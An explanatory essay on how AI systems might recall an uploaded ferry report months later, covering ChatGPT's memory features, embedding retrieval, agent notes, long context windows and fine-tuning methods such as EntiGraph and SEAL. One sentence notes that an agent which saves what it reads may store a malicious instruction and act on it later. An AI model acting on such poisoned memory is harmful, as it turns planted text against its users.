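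With saved notes, ChatGPT might have recorded that the user is reviewing a ferry company's report. She could have asked it to save the two facts, but in March she had no reason to think they would matter. An automatic profile would probably add that she is interested in ticket prices. In September, the model could tell her that she once uploaded a report on ferries, but it would then have to guess or ask for the file.

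Searching past chats recovers more. The March conversation still exists, so the model can find what it told her about prices. If they also discussed the yard's winter closure, it has half of the answer. It can recover the rest of the report only if the search also covers attachments. The model may not recover even that half. Khemani found that the record of recent conversations that ChatGPT inserted into new chats in 2025 contained the user's messages but not the model's replies, so it would have left out the model's summary of the report.

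If a product keeps the uploaded file, all 200,000 tokens are still there in September. The model can answer if the software opens the right file and finds both passages, which depends on document search rather than on remembering the user.

ChatGPT has had the features needed for this since May 2026 at the latest. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), memory for paying users could draw on files from 5 May, where that feature was available. On 14 May, OpenAI extended its file library, which keeps uploads until the user deletes them, to free accounts. Its example is a user asking what they should know about a document uploaded the day before. To meet the broad criterion, ChatGPT has to find the file itself. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a menu option for adding a saved file to a new chat, but using it doesn't count because the user is giving the model the report again.

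ChatGPT has met the broad criterion since 2024 for single facts that a user states in a chat, though not reliably. In May 2026, it became the first GPT-4-level chatbot that appears to meet the criterion for documents by design. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether it can answer two-step questions about an uploaded report months later, and the first files that free users could save in its library won't be six months old until mid-November 2026.

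## Retrieval, external memory and long contexts

A 300-page ferry report is about 200,000 tokens long, but the question about the *Maren* depends on two sentences. Retrieval software tries to find those sentences and puts only the passages it finds into the context window. With a large enough window, the model can read the whole report without a search, and some people expect windows to grow until they hold years of reading. Neither approach changes the weights, so both can meet the broad criterion but not the other two.

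### How a search finds a passage

Most of the preparation happens when the report arrives. Software splits it into passages, say 500 of them with 400 tokens each. An embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector, then computes one vector for each passage. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores each vector with its passage.

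When someone asks a question months later, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the software compares q with the vector v of every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) writes out for the memory of AI agents:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

To get the top half, the software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half is the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The software places the K passages with the highest scores in the context window with the question. The model then writes its answer. With K = 5, the passages total 2,000 tokens, or 1% of the report.

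Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. But suppose that they had only three, for how much a text concerns the *Maren*, repairs and the calendar. "In which month can the *Maren* not be serviced?" might get the vector (2, 2, 1). The third column of this table shows how three passages would score:

| Passage | Vector | Score for the question | Score for a follow-up search |
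|---|---|---|---|
| Page 3: only the Tolvik yard services the *Maren* | (3, 4, 0) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Page 7: the *Maren* is busiest in July | (4, 0, 3) | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Page 19: the Tolvik yard closes every February | (0, 3, 4) | 0.67 | 0.96 |

For page 3, the calculation is (2×3 + 2×4 + 1×0) / (3 × 5), or 14/15. If the software takes the two highest-scoring passages, the model gets pages 3 and 7 but not the sentence about February. It may then answer "July", the only month in the text it was given.

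### When the second passage looks irrelevant

Page 19 scores too low to be retrieved because it doesn't mention the *Maren*. It is connected to the question through the Tolvik yard, which the question doesn't mention. Raising K helps in a toy example with three passages, but a real report on a ferry company might have fifty passages about the *Maren* and various months that all score higher than page 19.

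One remedy is for the model to search again after reading page 3. Its new query, "When is the Tolvik yard closed?", might have the vector (0, 4, 3), in which case page 19 scores 0.96 and comes first. *Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025) found that repeated search helped most with questions of this kind, where an unstated link joins two pieces of evidence. It did little for simple comparisons between two things named in the question, and sometimes made those answers slightly worse by bringing in irrelevant text.

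Another remedy is to record the links when the report arrives. Software extracts statements such as "*Maren*, serviced by, Tolvik yard" and "Tolvik yard, closed in, February" and joins them into a graph, a network of names and relations. A search that starts at the *Maren* can then follow the links to February, even though the two texts have little in common. This works only if the software extracted both statements correctly. Combining the two remedies also helps, since *Beyond Static Retrieval* found that graph-based systems still struggled with harder questions unless they could search repeatedly.

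Longer chains remain difficult, and every method tested in *Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) did worse as the number of steps grew. In methods that search repeatedly, an early mistake misdirects the later steps. The paper's own graph method was only competitive with the others on two-step questions, but on four-step questions it found the needed passages about a third more often.

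Better searching also can't supply a fact that no passage states. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) separates cases where the search missed the right passage from those where it found the designated passage but the passage lacked the needed fact. Searching again and reordering the results raised accuracy by 25.3% when the search had missed the passage, but made practically no difference when the passage lacked the fact, which happened in 27.3% of all reasoning steps. Splitting a report into passages can cause a similar problem. If the passage from page 19 says only "the yard closes every February", and the name Tolvik is in the paragraph before, the passage alone doesn't answer the question.

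### What one vector can't represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that giving each text a single vector limits which results a search can return. Suppose a store holds n documents and users may ask for any combination of k of them. For every combination, there must be some question vector that scores those k documents above all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. This is possible only if the vectors have enough numbers, d:

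d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof puts a small ball around each question vector. If two questions need different combinations of documents, their vectors must be far enough apart that the balls don't overlap, and a space with d dimensions has room for only a limited number of balls.

A report with 200 facts, each in its own passage, has 19,900 pairs of passages. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, the bound is only five numbers per vector, so the theorem itself is no obstacle to two-step questions about one report. The bound becomes a serious constraint when a question needs many passages at once. To be able to return any set of 1,000 documents out of 100,000, a system needs vectors of at least 2,334 numbers, and most web-scale search uses vectors of fewer than 1,000.

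Weller and colleagues' experiments are more worrying, because real embedding models do far worse than the theorem allows. The test set, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to get even a fifth of the correct documents into their first 100 results. In a version with just 46 documents, none found every correct document in its first 20 results. Yet vectors of 12 numbers are enough for this small version if a program adjusts them directly to fit the answers. Training an embedding model on similar examples barely helped, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the failure.

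Other search methods avoid the problem but have their own weaknesses. BM25, an old method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in the small version, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with all 46 documents of the small version in its context window, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. These results suggest using a search that takes little compute to narrow the archive down to a few dozen passages, then having a language model read those passages in full.

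### GPT-4 with a document store

The best candidate for the first GPT-4-level system to meet the broad criterion is GPT-4 itself, connected to an ordinary document store. Retrieval already existed when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, stored text doesn't decay, and GPT-4 could combine two passages in its prompt. Its standard window could hold well over a dozen 400-token passages. A report that a developer stored that March would have been six months old in September, so no such system could have qualified before September 2023.

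This date is an inference from how the parts work, not from a recorded test. A developer who used a single search would often have missed page 19, but letting GPT-4 write a second query required only a little more software. The date is much earlier than May 2026, when ChatGPT appears to have met the criterion for documents, because a developer had to build a 2023 system, while ChatGPT's file memory is a ready-made product.

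### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools, see the results and decide what to do next. Many agents both read from and write to their store. Several influential designs date from 2023. Reflexion saves the model's criticisms of its own failed attempts, and Voyager saves working code as skills for later tasks. Generative Agents, a simulation of characters in a small town, keeps a log of each character's observations. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes how the system ranks these observations by how recent, important and relevant they are.

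The wording of a note affects what the agent can do with it later. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a system learns that a woman called Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When someone asks whether she would write one from a distant resort, the search returns a note that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and the model answers "Maybe". The store contained enough information to work out the real condition.

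In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much notes help an agent with frozen weights. They work for The Memory Company and tested its product, so the results deserve some caution, although they released their data and code. The agent handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. A program checked whether the bank's database was left in the right state. The agent worked in four successive rounds, trying every request once per round.

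After each attempt, the agent wrote down a rule for handling a certain kind of situation. The researchers compared two stores of these rules. For the "experience" store, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. For the "instruction" store, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. A control agent could search the policies but kept no notes.

| Model | Notes | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Solved tasks that stayed solved |
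|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | – |
| Mistral Large | Experience | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | Instruction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 0.83 |

The last column is the chance that an agent that solved a task on one attempt solved it again on the next. The two stores led to success on different tasks, so the experience store's higher figure doesn't show that lessons an agent works out for itself last longer than lessons it receives. The control had also solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Mistral Large solved with the experience store, but only 10 of the 32 it solved with the instruction store. The instruction figure therefore covers many more hard tasks. Agents can also repeat a success without memory. Sonnet 5 without notes repeated its successes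 70% of the time, so the notes added about 13 percentage points.

The notes were also useful to a different model. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% with its own. Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. This matters over a delay of months because the model may change in that time.

The study is limited evidence about remembering a text, though. The agents repeated the same 97 tasks, and those with the instruction store had seen the correct actions for a task before trying it again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognise the situation. They ran each condition only once and did not test new types of task or a delay of months.

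*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers much more varied work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five connected assignments. In one task, a chip engineer's assistant first lists the bug fixes that affect the company's processor, then reuses that list in tests and repairs, and finally writes a notice for customers. To reach the next assignment, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The agent can keep notes and skills from one task to the next, but its weights stay fixed.

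Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code did best among 17 combinations of model and software. It passed 42.17% of the 600 assignments without a retry and 47.67% with one retry after feedback. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median combination passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks but all five in 8.33%.

Most of that drop could come from multiplying the pass rates of the five assignments, rather than from the agent losing track of its earlier work. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five about 24% of the time, which is close to Opus 5's result. Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% at the later stages, counting only the tasks that reached each stage. These rates don't decline steadily, although the tasks that reach the later stages are probably easier. Measuring how much the notes contribute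 would require comparing these runs with runs in which the software wipes the agent's memory before each task. The team acknowledges this but did not make the comparison.

However, the software around the model matters a lot. With a retry, the same six models passed an average of 28.17% of assignments in one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 16.75% in another, OpenClaw. The programs differ in more than how they handle notes, so memory may account for only part of that gap.

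### Fifteen million tokens

A long enough context window might let an assistant remember its work without search or new weights. An assistant that keeps 30,000 tokens of text for every day of work would have 15 million tokens after 500 days, by which time a new employee would know the job well. If the context window can hold all of them, the model can use the full record whenever it answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a version of this idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called learning within the context window a slightly weaker and shorter-term form of human learning on the job, and described longer contexts as an engineering problem rather than a research problem.

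Leading models would need context windows about 15 times larger. Epoch AI, writing when Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, estimated that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year. But Johnson already had a million-token window in early 2024, and *Beyond Context Length* (2026) still gives a million tokens as the limit for current models. Patel also complained to Amodei that windows had grown quickly until about 2023 and much less since.

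The 30,000 tokens a day also assumes that the work consists of reading text. Epoch AI uses the same number for a person's daily reading, adds about 60,000 tokens for their thoughts, and rounds the total up to 100,000. At that rate, 15 million tokens last 150 days instead of 500. If the assistant learns by watching a screen, two images a second at 250 tokens each use 500 tokens a second. A million tokens then cover about half an hour of computer use, and 15 million cover a little over eight hours, or one working day. The text estimate is the relevant one for remembering reports, and it makes the idea look feasible, but the screen estimate is a problem for anyone who hopes that a long window will let a model learn a whole job.

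Long contexts also require more computation for attention, the operation with which a model relates each token to all the tokens before it. In full attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so reading 15 million tokens takes about 225 times as many as reading one million. A key-value cache saves the system from repeating that work for every question, but the cache is also 15 times larger, and the model has to read all of it for every token it writes. Amodei named storing this cache in the chips' memory as the main difficulty. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens because it cost too much to run. With retrieval, the model might read only 2,000 tokens.

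A model also has to make good use of what is in the window. Models have very quickly become better at finding things there. The MRCR v2 test hides several similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. At a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. R&D World notes that the 76% is Anthropic's own figure, and gives 26.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-item version, in texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, as Willison reports. Developers use different versions of the test, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but finding a passage no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

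Reasoning over long inputs is less reliable. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 texts of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic tasks, but all failed badly as the tasks became harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested chains of logical deduction. Most models declined sharply after 10 steps and GPT-5.5 held up until 16, even though the inputs were well below the advertised limits. Longer chains also came with longer inputs, so the test can't fully separate the effect of input length from that of reasoning depth.

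Longer inputs alone seem to make models perform somewhat worse. When *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added other text to prompts containing hard mathematics problems, the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens about those problems. The four models whose losses the paper details did 9% to 15% worse. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised decision model all became less accurate beyond 16,000 tokens, and all three made least use of evidence near the middle of the input.

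None of these four reasoning tests included GPT-6 Astra, so their results may understate what the best model of October 2026 can do. Most of the tests are also harder than the two-step question about the *Maren*. A current model should usually answer that question correctly with the whole ferry report in its context window. This doesn't show how well it would do after 500 days of reading, because no leading model can yet take in that much text at once.

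### Is looking something up remembering?

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues that treating a growing store as learning is a category error. It compares the store to a diary. Someone who writes down a lesson will look it up only if a new situation reminds them of the old one, while someone who has absorbed the lesson has it available everywhere. An agent with a thousand notes still starts every session with the same weights, and it loses everything it learned if the notes are missing.

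They support this with a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose that a field has k concepts and that the right answer for each pair follows a rule the model never met in training. A frozen model can look up the pairs in its store. On other pairs, it is right at most a fraction α of the time, however good the examples in its prompt are. To reach an overall accuracy of A, the store must then contain at least

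(A − α) / (1 − α) × C(k, 2)

worked examples. With 200 concepts, a target of 90% and an α of 60%, that is three-quarters of 19,900 pairs, or 14,925 examples. A model that can learn the rule in its weights may need far fewer, because it doesn't have to see most of the pairs.

The number of stored examples the theorem requires depends on α. If the model can already apply the rule once the facts are in its context, α reaches the target and the theorem requires none. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they have no experiment with a leading model. The ferry question is one of these easy cases, because any GPT-4-level model knows that a closed yard can't service a ship and needs only the two facts. Their argument is much stronger for something like a firm's unwritten conventions for drafting contracts, which a model may not be able to infer from a handful of examples.

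The best case for external memory starts from how people use written lists. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) draws on the psychologist Donald Norman, who argued that a list changes a person's task from recalling an item to finding and recognising it, rather than simply adding to their memory. On this view, it makes sense to judge the person together with the list, or the model together with its store. A store is also easy to correct, keeps the exact wording and lets its owner inspect its contents. Xu and colleagues accept most of this and recommend keeping retrieval for facts that change or belong to one user. But they warn that an agent that saves whatever it reads may also save a malicious instruction and act on it in later sessions.

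Amodei and Patel had much the same disagreement. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints he saw about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that a model can read the code into its context and immediately have what a new employee might take six months to learn. But Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and they may never write much of it down. If Patel is right that programming is unusual, the main weakness of an external memory is that some knowledge never gets into it. That is less of a problem for a text, which is already written down.

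An external store doesn't help with a fact that nobody thinks to look up. If a user asks in September for a maintenance plan for the whole fleet, a system with a store will avoid booking the *Maren* for February only if something prompts it to search for the yard's opening times. Whether a fine-tuned model would notice the clash unprompted is a separate question.

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the practical side of the dispute. An agent would encounter a set of concepts one at a time over many sessions, then answer questions that combine them in new ways. The researchers would compare stored examples, stored rules, trained weights and a mixture, giving each the same experience and computing budget, and would also run the test with the stored material withheld. Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would be false for the field tested, and retrieval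 might be all it needs, if the system with frozen weights consistently did as well as those whose weights can change.

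## Fine-tuning a model on new text

Fine-tuning a model on the report might let it plan the fleet's maintenance without booking the *Maren* for February, even if it doesn't search for the report. For this to work, training has to store the report's facts in the model's weights, and the model has to be able to reason with them. Researchers have made much more progress on storing facts than on getting models to reason with them.

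### What a training step does

Fine-tuning on a document uses the same next-token penalty as the original training. The loss is its average over the N tokens of the text:

L(W) = −(1/N) Σ log p_W(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

W stands for the weights and x_i for the i-th token. Software calculates how L would change if each weight increased slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient, and the software moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers L:

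new W = W − η × gradient of L

The learning rate η is a small number such as 0.0001. Suppose the text is "Only the Tolvik yard services the *Maren*", and the model at first gives the ship's name a probability of 0.001, for a penalty of 6.9. After enough steps, the probability might be 0.5 and the penalty 0.7. Strictly speaking, the model has only become better at finishing that sentence, since the formula doesn't include the questions a user might ask months later.

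Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so developers often train an adapter instead. Most of a model's weights sit in large square or rectangular matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, an adapter of the usual kind, called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training changes only A and B, which together have 2dr weights. With d = 8,192 and a rank r of 16, that is 262,144 weights, or about 0.4% of the 67 million in W. The adapter can make only some changes to W, because A reduces d numbers to r before B expands them back to d. But the adapter fits in a small file, and a developer can load it when needed or merge it into W permanently.

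### Getting a fact into the weights

Early results were discouraging. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about American news from August to November 2023, which was too recent for the models they tested to know. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 48.1% correctly unaided, presumably through educated guesses. Fine-tuning it on the relevant Wikipedia text raised this only to 50.4%, and adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%. Without fine-tuning but with a retrieval system, the same model scored 87.5%. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the plain text lowered its score from 35.3% to 21.9%.

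Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that new facts could also do harm. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each factual question many times, with ten different prompts, and treated a fact as new if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of new facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts it already had. The more of them it learned, the more often it was wrong about other things. A simple formula fitted the results well:

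accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same for new facts. Once the model has learned the whole set, the formula predicts 44.2% if every fact was already known and 28.6% if every fact was new. Stopping after five to ten passes through the data instead of 50 avoided most of the damage. But by then the model had learned only a small part of the new material, so stopping early doesn't help someone who wants it to remember a report.

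*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports later evidence about the cause. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model fine-tuned on the ferry report might begin to name Tolvik when asked about a shipyard in Portugal.

It is now easy to fine-tune a model to state a single new fact. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught models with 7 to 8 billion weights one changed fact at a time, such as a person's new citizenship. Shi trained a separate adapter for each fact, making 40 passes over one sentence and six paraphrases. The models then stated the new fact correctly 97% to 100% of the time. A 300-page report is harder to teach because it contains hundreds of facts and usually states each one once.

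### Rewriting the text

Language models need to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces EntiGraph, a method that provides this variety by expanding a small collection of texts into a much larger one. GPT-4 Turbo first listed the important people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and short books, which totalled 1.3 million tokens. It then took pairs and groups of three from each list and wrote a passage about how they were related in that text. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so one text can yield thousands of different passages. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the originals.

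Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the new text and tested it with 4,609 four-option questions about the articles.

| Model | Access to the articles during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | None | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | Retrieval | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |
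| GPT-4 | Whole article | 86.09% |

Llama scored lower after training on the original articles alone than it had before. Training on repeated paraphrases helped, but the gains slowed so much that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same method, attributes this to the lack of variety in paraphrases. Training on EntiGraph text gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. Combining the two beat retrieval alone, whereas in Ovadia and colleagues' news test, fine-tuning made Mistral's answers with retrieval slightly worse.

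The retrieval system almost always found the right article, but Llama still got about 40% of the questions wrong. Many of those errors therefore probably came from poor reading rather than missing information. A GPT-4-level model that learned from the same text might do much better, but Yang and colleagues didn't train one. They also needed about 350 tokens of generated text for each token of the original, so the ferry report's 200,000 tokens would become 70 million.

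It may seem odd that rewriting adds anything, since the new text contains no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which a document is a set of stated links between entities, and training memorises exactly the links that the text states. When the writing model describes a pair that a chain of stated links connects, it adds the direct link. After t such passages, the share of pairs that the trained model knows is roughly

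accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of pairs linked in the original, and C depends on how many other pairs a chain can connect. The sum is over groups of pairs, because some pairs are quicker to fill in than others. μ(k) is the share of pairs in group k, and a_k is the chance that one new passage supplies such a pair. As t grows, accuracy levels off at p + C, because rewriting can't supply a link that doesn't follow from the text. The curve closely matched the measured scores.

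The trained model may also not be doing the reasoning itself. If a generated passage about the *Maren* and February says that the ship can't be serviced that month, the model that wrote the passage has already done the reasoning, and the trained model only has to recall the conclusion. Yang and colleagues give a single, hand-picked example in which their trained model went beyond recall. It compared a journalist's articles on American dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*, although no generated passage had covered both.

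### A model that writes its own training text

GPT-4 Turbo was much more capable than the student model it wrote for, so the student may have benefited from conclusions drawn by a stronger model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could write its own training text. The paper's system, SEAL, prompts Qwen2.5-7B to list several implications of a short passage. SEAL then trains an adapter on the list and tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

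The researchers also trained the model to write more useful lists. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The researchers kept the list that led to the best test score for each passage and trained the model to write lists like those. This is a form of reinforcement learning where the reward is how much the model remembers afterwards. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, first when it learned one passage at a time and then when it learned 200 together.

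| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two rounds of practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage was still useless in 2025, as it had been in 2023. However, a model with 7 billion weights could write its own study material, and after practice this material was at least as good as that of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When there were 200 passages to learn, even the material the smaller model wrote before practice worked better than GPT-4.1's.

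Zweiger and colleagues chose simple passages that the model could fully understand when they were in its context. Even so, fewer than half of its answers were right, and some of those would have been right without any training. Practice is also slow, because scoring one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, and it requires passages that come with questions and answers. A ferry report has none, although the model could write them while the report is still in its context. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) applies the approach to the newer Qwen3-8B and notes that a "self-edit" could in principle be any procedure a system uses to change itself, including new code.

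### Facts that work in one direction

A model may learn a sentence and still fail when a question reverses its order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that when the models were then asked for the film's director, they were no more likely to give her name than random words. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare even in a collection that large.

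The ferry report has the same problem. "Only the Tolvik yard services the *Maren*" puts the yard first, so training teaches the model to produce the ship's name after the yard's. To answer "Which yard services the *Maren*?", the model must produce the yard's name after the ship's. The reversed fact must also follow from the original, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) includes this condition in its definition. The sentence implies that the *Maren* goes only to Tolvik for service, but not that Tolvik services only the *Maren*, so a model that answers as if it implied both has learned something false.

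Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity test on a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the whole training set in its context window, the model answered almost every reversed question correctly. After plain fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none right, and always preferred the names that had appeared at the end of training sentences. Since the model could reverse the facts when they were in its context, the problem was therefore in how fine-tuning had stored them.

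The researchers then used in-context learning, which had worked better, to improve fine-tuning. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to draw conclusions linking each document to the rest of the set. Fine-tuning on this enlarged set worked about as well as having everything in context, and better in some tests.

Another experiment used 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Plain fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other articles indirectly supported the reversed fact. For the same reason, a real report may be easier to learn than a list of unrelated sentences. But when the only information about a thing was the group it belonged to, the model had trouble working out its other properties. Adding more articles or putting them in context didn't help much.

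Other remedies don't require anyone to write out the reversed facts. Golovneva and colleagues trained on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) added only a special kind of example, without using reversed data or changing the training method. A model with a billion weights then answered half of the reversed questions correctly. For a developer with a particular report, adding the reversed sentences is simpler and works better.

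### Saying a fact and using it

Questions that combine two learned facts are harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples. For each couple, one fact named a person's spouse and another named the spouse's city of birth. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on questions and answers about each fact, in 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models how such questions work. They tested the models on the other 243 couples.

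All four models had learned the individual facts, and they did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers named this failure the two-hop curse. Two attempts to fix it by controlling the network's internal processing made no difference.

Their explanation is that the middle fact has to play two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to produce the word "Hay", while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. If the model writes the name down, it can then read it as an input and continue to the next fact. Otherwise, the internal pattern that makes it say "Hay" may not be one it can use to look up a city. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews other work consistent with this, in which a model often finds the middle fact correctly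 but its later layers don't use it.

Models did get some two-step questions right without written steps if the two facts had appeared in the same training document. They also answered about 20% correctly when they had learned one fact in fine-tuning and the other in their original training. For example, a model learned in fine-tuning which real programming language was an invented person's favourite, and had to name that language's creator, which it had learned in its original training.

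Shi studied this second situation. After plain fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered about 30% of the questions correctly, and one with 14 billion answered 38%. On similar questions about facts from their original training, the smaller models scored 51% to 54% and the larger one 61%. In a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Shi replaced only the internal state for the middle fact with the state the original model has when it reads the right name. Accuracy on one form of the questions rose from under 30% to about 54%. The model could do the second step, but fine-tuning had stored the first fact in a form that the second step couldn't use.

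The remedy adds two terms to the loss:

loss = L + 3 × (L_read + L_keep)

If the new fact is that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan, L_read measures how far the model's internal state after "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" is from the original model's state after "This is about Japan". L_keep keeps the entries for other people from changing. With these terms, the smaller models scored 62% to 71% and the larger one scored 78%, all better than they did with their own older knowledge. On the smaller models, an established alternative in which a language model writes practice reasoning for every fact did no better than plain fine-tuning.

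This result comes from one researcher's preprint, which mostly covers one changed fact at a time, but it held on several tests. On Balesni and colleagues' questions with one real fact, Llama 3 8B improved from 17% to 49%, where the highest possible score was 67%. The *Maren* question is still open, because the method copies how the original model represents something it has already learned, such as Japan. The original model has learned nothing about the Tolvik yard, and both of the facts to be combined are new.

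### Training text for the *Maren*

A developer who wants a model to learn the ferry report could start with the two sentences about the yard and generate further text from them. This is what each kind of text should make possible:

| Training text | Question the model should then be able to answer |
|---|---|
| "Only the Tolvik yard services the *Maren*." (page 3) | Name a ship that the Tolvik yard services. |
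| "The *Maren* is serviced at the Tolvik yard and nowhere else." | Which yard services the *Maren*? |
| "The Tolvik yard closes every February." (page 19) | When does the Tolvik yard close? |
| "Q: Which yard closes in February? A: The Tolvik yard." | Which yard closes in February? |
| "The *Maren* depends on the Tolvik yard, which closes every February." | In which month can the *Maren* not be serviced? Possibly, even without written steps. |
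| "Q: In which month can the *Maren* not be serviced? A: February." | The same question, but from recall. |

A model trained on only the first four texts should still be able to answer the question about the *Maren* if it writes out the steps, but probably not otherwise. The fifth row puts both facts in one document without stating the conclusion. The last row states the answer, so including it would make the test useless.

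An EntiGraph-style program could produce that last row by accident, since the *Maren* and February are one of the pairs it would write about. So a tester has to search the generated text for the conclusions before asking the model for them. It's safer to ask questions that combine two reports. If an insurer in a second invented report requires every ferry to have a service in February, answering "Which ship can't meet the insurer's rule?" requires a link that no program working on one report at a time would have written.

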